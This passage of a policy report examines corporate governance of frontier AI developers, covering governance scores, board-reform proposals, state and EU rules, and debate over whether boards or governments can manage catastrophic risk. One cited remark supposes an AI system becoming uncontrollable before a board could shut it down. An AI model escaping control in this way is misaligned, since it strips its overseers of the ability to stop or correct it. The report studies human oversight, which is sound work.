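| Amazon | 10% or less | 0% | 21% |
| Naver | 90% | 0% | 18% |
| xAI | 10% or less | 0% | 16% |
| Meta | 10% or less | 0% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 10% | 12% |

Anthropic's 75% is for the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The three developers under a founder or parent company score lowest in this table, but 12 companies are too few to show that control by one person causes poor governance. G42, an Abu Dhabi company chaired by the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser, scored 38% overall, more than OpenAI. SaferAI, the nonprofit whose researchers did the scoring, had helped write G42's framework, so that score warrants some caution.

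Naver's framework gives the board or its risk committee the final decision on a model, but the company scored only 10% for how it reports risks to senior managers and the board. Its directors could therefore make that decision without knowing much about the model. xAI scored 0% on reporting.

The researchers graded only the frameworks, so Meta and Google DeepMind got little credit for the board committees at Meta and Alphabet. This method can also give companies credit for promises they don't keep, which is probably a worse problem. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, a document that describes a model and its test results.

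Some of the scores are out of date. Anthropic's 25% for board oversight is based on version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, which it replaced with version 3 in February 2026. The score is probably too low now that Anthropic has a safety and risk committee. xAI's framework dates from before SpaceX bought the company, so its score doesn't measure how well SpaceX's board oversees xAI.

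## Which further reforms have been proposed, and what would each change?

Founders, investors, trustees or fellow directors choose the directors of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Some reformers want to give seats to people not chosen by any of these groups. Others would change what directors may own, what they must know or what they can do.

### Who should choose the directors?

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to choose many of the directors at large AI companies. Under his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill introduced in June 2026, companies with more than $200 million in annual AI revenue would issue enough new shares to a public fund to give it half of their equity. Seven commissioners would vote those shares and elect as many directors as the votes allowed. The president would pick the commissioners from lists submitted by congressional leaders,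 and the Senate would have to confirm them. Commissioners couldn't own any stake in an AI company or have worked for one in the previous two years.

This would end most founders' control. If the bill applied to all of Meta, instead of making it separate its AI business first, Mark Zuckerberg's share of the votes would fall from 61% to about 30%. The government would also receive half of every class of shares, which seems to include the special shares that elect directors at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's trust and the commission would then hold one Class T share each, and neither could outvote the other.

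The government's directors would pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even against shareholders' interests, and nobody could sue them for it. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* objects that these directors would serve political ends and favour companies with connections to the White House. It adds that directors with the same instructions at every developer could lead rivals to coordinate, although the bill forbids this.

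The bill would also give the public a financial reason to want AI companies to grow. According to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026), Sanders expects the fund to be worth nearly $7 trillion and to pay every American more than $1,000 a year. If AI share prices fell by 10%, each payment would eventually fall by about $100. The commissioners would have no money at stake, but the politicians who choose them would be elected by people who receive these payments.

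The United States has tried smaller versions of this. When the Trump administration let Nippon Steel buy US Steel in 2025, it obtained a "golden share" that lets the president name a director and veto some plant closures. That September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had stopped the company from ending work at a plant in Illinois. Government power over a company can evidently work quickly, though here the administration used it to protect jobs. At the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the president used to appoint five of the 18 directors. George W. Bush stopped filling those seats in 2004, and the government had to rescue the company four years later.

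TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gives the bill virtually no chance of passing. It also notes that Norway's public fund, which Sanders admires, won't own more than 10% of any listed company.

Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act, first introduced in 2018, would let employees elect at least 40% of the board at large American companies. She didn't write it with AI in mind, but it would give OpenAI's staff four of the company's nine seats. Employee directors would know about problems that managers leave out of board papers. They could also have warned OpenAI's old board how staff would react to Sam Altman's dismissal.

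But OpenAI's employees overwhelmingly opposed Altman's dismissal, and many had shares to sell, so directors they elected might have protected him and the share price. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024) warns that the employees' success in opposing the dismissal could embolden employees elsewhere to defy unpopular board decisions.

Germany gives employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of its largest companies, though the shareholders' side can usually win a tied vote. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a 1994 reform that ended a similar requirement for some new companies. They found that employee directors increased investment but had little effect on wages. Volkswagen's employee directors didn't prevent it from cheating on emissions tests, so there is little reason to expect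 such directors to be a strong safeguard for the public.

The public could also have a more direct say. In IAI's *We need to democratize AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas argue that controlling powerful companies is too important to leave to appointed directors or slow state bureaucracies, and they want corporate governance with a better claim to represent humanity. A panel of randomly chosen citizens could, for example, interview candidates and fill a few board seats. Ireland used such a panel before its 2018 referendum on abortion, but that panel gave advice and voters made the decision. A panel that chose directors would disband afterwards, so nobody could hold its members responsible for a bad choice.

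Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) object that Anthropic and OpenAI take investors' money and then let "self-appointed individuals" decide how much profit to give up. They are concerned for investors, but the public doesn't choose these people either. An outside body could choose them instead.

The news agency Reuters has a version of this. Its trustees hold a single share with special powers to protect its independence, and two judges from the European Court of Human Rights have helped to vet new trustees. The trustees were supposed to stop anyone from owning more than 15% of Reuters, but in 2008 they let the Thomson family's company take a majority in return for promises about editorial independence. They may have been right, but careful vetting did not keep them from waiving the limit.

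### Cutting directors' ties

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California charities and other groups, campaigned for OpenAI's nonprofit to be independent of the company. The simplest reform would require most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors to have no seat on the company's board. OpenAI objects that separate boards would fragment its governance.

Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic, shows that a separate foundation can be willing to use its power over a company. In October 2025, the company's chair and six other directors announced that they would leave because the foundation that controls it wanted faster changes to the board. But the foundation was trying to fix a business that had been losing ground to a competitor. The foundation's chair then became chair of the company's board, which restored some of the overlap between the two.

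*AI Governance*, by the investment firm Variant, recommends separating control of a company from most of its financial value. The clothing company Patagonia did this by putting its voting stock, worth 2% of the equity, in a trust and giving the other 98% to a nonprofit that funds climate work. OpenAI could do something similar by moving the Foundation's special voting shares to a new body and leaving the Foundation with its ordinary shares. The people who could halt a model would then have no $100 billion holding to protect, but they would also have less reason to care whether the company was well run. Patagonia's founding family also still has a lot of influence over its trust.

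Longer bans on financial ties are easier to write. Under Britain's corporate governance code, a former employee usually counts as independent only after five years, compared with three on the American exchanges. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, would have failed the five-year test in 2025 but passed it when he joined the Foundation in 2026. A ban can also apply after someone leaves a board. Governors of the Federal Reserve who leave before the end of their term can't work for a member bank for two years. A similar rule would have delayed OpenAI's hiring of Fidji Simo from its board and Anthropic's hiring of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar from its trust. Such bans would shrink the pool of candidates, because most experts in the field have worked for a developer.

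Not For Private Gain proposes that OpenAI publish its reasons for calling each director independent. Listed American companies already have to disclose many of the relationships their boards considered when judging independence, so a stock market listing would achieve part of this without a new law.

Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it and can make its effects worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore paid some advisers more when the people they were advising overestimated the value of a jar of coins. The advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. A director with ties to a customer might likewise feel freer to vote on that customer's contract after disclosing them, so directors who disclose a conflict should also recuse themselves from the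 vote.

### Approving directors

A law could require every frontier developer to have a safety expert on its board, just as banks must have someone with risk experience on theirs. Defining "expert" would be difficult, but a regulator could avoid writing a precise definition by judging each candidate individually.

The European Central Bank assesses the experience, reputation, conflicts of interest and available time of directors at the eurozone's largest banks, and whether each board as a whole has the right mix of knowledge. Reviewers assessing OpenAI's board in a similar way might have asked whether two serving bank chief executives had enough time for it, and why the company's board had no voting AI researcher.

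Ball's (2025) argument in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* could support such reviews, though he doesn't propose them. He thinks the law should regulate frontier AI firms instead of individual models, because models change almost weekly and any technical threshold soon goes out of date. Directors change much more slowly, so reviewing them would fit this approach well.

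A regulator that vets directors can still approve the wrong person. In 2010, Britain's financial regulator accepted Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little banking experience, as chair of the Co-operative Bank. Three years later the bank had a £1.5 billion capital shortfall, and Flowers told members of Parliament that it had £3 billion in assets when it had £47 billion. Vetting directors would be harder for an AI regulator, because even leading researchers disagree about what a competent director should believe. The regulator might also reject unusual candidates who would ask awkward questions.

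Some industries test the people who do dangerous work instead of the directors. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI's safety team, argued in The Atlantic that AI developers need the kind of safeguards used at nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). American reactor operators must pass an exam to get an individual licence. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the nuclear industry also set up an institute that sends experts from other companies to inspect each plant. Boards of AI developers could learn a lot from such inspections, but rivals would have to trust each other with their secrets.

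### Giving safety directors more power

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets the audit committee of a listed company hire its own lawyers and advisers, and requires the company to pay whatever the committee decides is appropriate. Congress could extend this right to safety committees so that they have their own staff. Managers could reasonably object that this would duplicate work, though the cost would be small. The law would also need to give the committees access to models and internal messages, which would be harder to get than money.

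Directors might also need protection from dismissal. A company's charter could, for example, bar the removal of a safety committee member for a year after the committee halted a release, except for serious misconduct. Similarly, under European privacy law, a company can't dismiss or punish data protection officers for doing their job, must give them the resources they need, and must let them report to its top management.

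The obvious danger is that a bad director becomes hard to remove. Fried and Reiter cite Ben & Jerry's as a warning. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board with authority over the company's social mission. The board and Unilever later fought in court over sales in Israeli-occupied territory, and Ben & Jerry's accused Unilever of dismissing the ice cream company's chief executive for supporting its activism. According to Gioino's (2026) summary of the paper in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, only three companies have had guardians who could override investors. Of these, Ben & Jerry's "ended in spectacular failure", OpenAI had already had one meltdown, and Anthropic had just filed to list its shares.

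Three companies are too few to show that mission guardians don't work, and the Ben & Jerry's case also shows why they might need protection. In December 2025 its new parent, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, introduced a nine-year limit on directors' terms, which made the board's chair ineligible to continue. A term limit is an ordinary governance rule, but this one removed one of the parent's main opponents. In their summary of *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026) on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Fried and Reiter say Anthropic's structure makes a similar meltdown much less likely.

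Protecting directors won't achieve much if the staff who inform them can still lose their jobs. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 said the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denies this. A safety committee could review such dismissals before they took effect, which would also help the company when a dismissal was justified.

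Another reform would make directors personally liable for reckless decisions. Since 2016, British law has allowed senior bank managers, including some board members, to be imprisoned for up to seven years if they recklessly take a decision that causes their bank to fail. A similar law for AI developers could punish directors who approved a release after ignoring clear evidence of catastrophic danger. The threat of punishment might lead directors to ask for such evidence or read it more carefully.

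Personal liability might also deter good candidates. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court held directors of Trans Union personally liable for approving its sale too hastily. Insurance for directors was already becoming expensive, and the next year Delaware let companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness. *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?* (2021), by S. Lakshmi Naaraayanan and Kasper Meisner Nielsen, found that independent directors in India were more likely to leave boards when their legal risk increased. Liability for recklessness would be much safer than liability for honest mistakes, because a cautious director could avoid it by taking warnings seriously.

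### What current law asks of boards

California, New York and Illinois have written rules for frontier developers, but these mostly concern documents, incidents and audits. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers boards in more detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a company a straightforward way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

| Rule | Main demands on developers | What it asks of boards |
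| --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice | Assess and reduce severe risks, and decide who is responsible for them | Assign oversight to a board committee or another suitable independent body |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents | Send directors the reports from an internal whistleblowing channel every quarter |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | No rule on who directors are or what they must know |
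| Illinois's SB 315 | Undergo outside audits | No rule on who directors are or what they must know |

A company can meet the EU code's standard for risk oversight by giving oversight to a board committee or another independent body, and making a senior executive who doesn't run research or product development responsible for monitoring risk. It must also provide enough staff, money, information and computing power for the work. The code doesn't require a safety expert on the committee or give it a veto. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused.

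SB 53 could make a company's promise to have a board committee enforceable, though it doesn't require one. A developer has to describe its internal governance in its framework, and California can fine it up to $1 million for each violation if it doesn't follow that framework. A company that promised directors a briefing before every release would have to provide one until it changed the framework. The law also keeps a whistleblower's report about a director away from that director.

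Illinois requires audits but doesn't require directors to act on them. An auditor could find a serious flaw, and the board might still have no safety committee to receive the report, no expert to explain it and no power to delay the model without the chief executive's support.

New York already has a better rule for boards, although it applies to financial companies. Their directors must understand cybersecurity well enough to oversee it, with help from advisers if necessary, and must regularly review management's reports on it. The Department of Financial Services, which enforces the rule, will also house the state's new AI office. With few changes, the rule's wording could cover AI safety.

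### Can board reform carry the load?

Two of the directors who dismissed Altman have called for governments to regulate the AI industry. In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) wrote that they had joined the board hoping OpenAI's structure could be a model for others, but they concluded that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

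Both women had lost a fight with Altman, and OpenAI's new leaders rejected their account of it. But the women's conclusion doesn't depend on whether Altman misled them, because an honest chief executive with the same support from staff, investors and Microsoft could also have won.

OODA Loop reported that in a 2024 talk, Toner called for companies to report incidents and for independent auditors to check their work, so that companies aren't "grading their own homework". State laws now require some of this. According to Infobae, she said in November 2026 that she wanted different structures that involve more people with more perspectives.

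In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita (2023) drew lessons from the turmoil at OpenAI. He argued that ordinary corporate governance doesn't protect the public, and that unusual structures still have to withstand pressure from people who want profits. He thought independence wasn't enough either, because an independent director may not care about society. He also thought directors need to differ enough to challenge each other but not so much that they can't work together.

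Tallarita warns that if an AI system becomes uncontrollable, it will be too late for a safety-minded board to "pull the plug", as Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) reported. He thinks good boards can help during a transition, but that only governments can manage catastrophic risk in the long run. Leo Strine, who wrote the *Oracle* and Blue Bell decisions as a Delaware judge, seems to agree about the limits of boards. Strine (2025) stresses the "enduring importance of external regulation" for companies' use of AI.

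The best argument for regulation is that it can bind competitors at the same time. A board that delays a model by six months may lose customers and researchers to a less careful rival, and the public may get a dangerous model anyway. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University doubts that developers will keep their restrictions on what models can say as competition from Chinese models grows, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. An American law would delay a cautious company's American rivals too, so the company would lose less by waiting, but the law would do little about Chinese rivals.

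Ball argues against relying on government. He expects ordinary regulators to adapt too slowly, and estimates that the cost of a given AI capability falls about tenfold a year. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. At Ball's rate, the cost of a capability would fall about thirtyfold between those dates. A board can order a change within a day, and it has access to secrets that a regulator might have to go to court to obtain.

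Ball also opposes leaving developers to govern themselves, and proposes that government-licensed private bodies certify developers that choose to take part. In return, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Competition among certifiers could produce better methods, but it might also make them more lenient. Ball includes safeguards against this, which would have to be strong because developers would choose their own certifiers.

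Boards' knowledge advantage over policymakers is also smaller than it seems. OpenAI's staff saw suspicious activity before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but nobody has shown that OpenAI's directors knew about it. Toner, who advises American policymakers, accepts that Washington has a gap in its knowledge of AI but says congressional staff know more than people assume.

Another problem is that developers have started drafting their own regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal for federal rules was much more detailed about overriding state laws than about how to measure danger or who would assess it. Anthropic has proposed government testing modelled on aviation, but its leaked draft bill would have overridden so much state law that Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, didn't think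 it was clearly better than no bill.

Members of Congress have proposed stricter plans. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to halt the development of advanced AI and create a Cabinet-level agency for it, which would leave boards with much less to decide (Betz, *Employees at AI companies back Bernie Sanders bill cracking down on development*, 2026). A bipartisan House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous. It would also require companies to report incidents and build the technical means to carry out such orders (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026).

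Even that bill would depend on people inside the companies to report danger. The department can't order a shutdown until it learns of the danger, and managers who had missed or dismissed the first signs wouldn't report them. A board committee with its own staff would have a better chance of noticing those signs, and it could stop the model while the department was still deciding whether to act.
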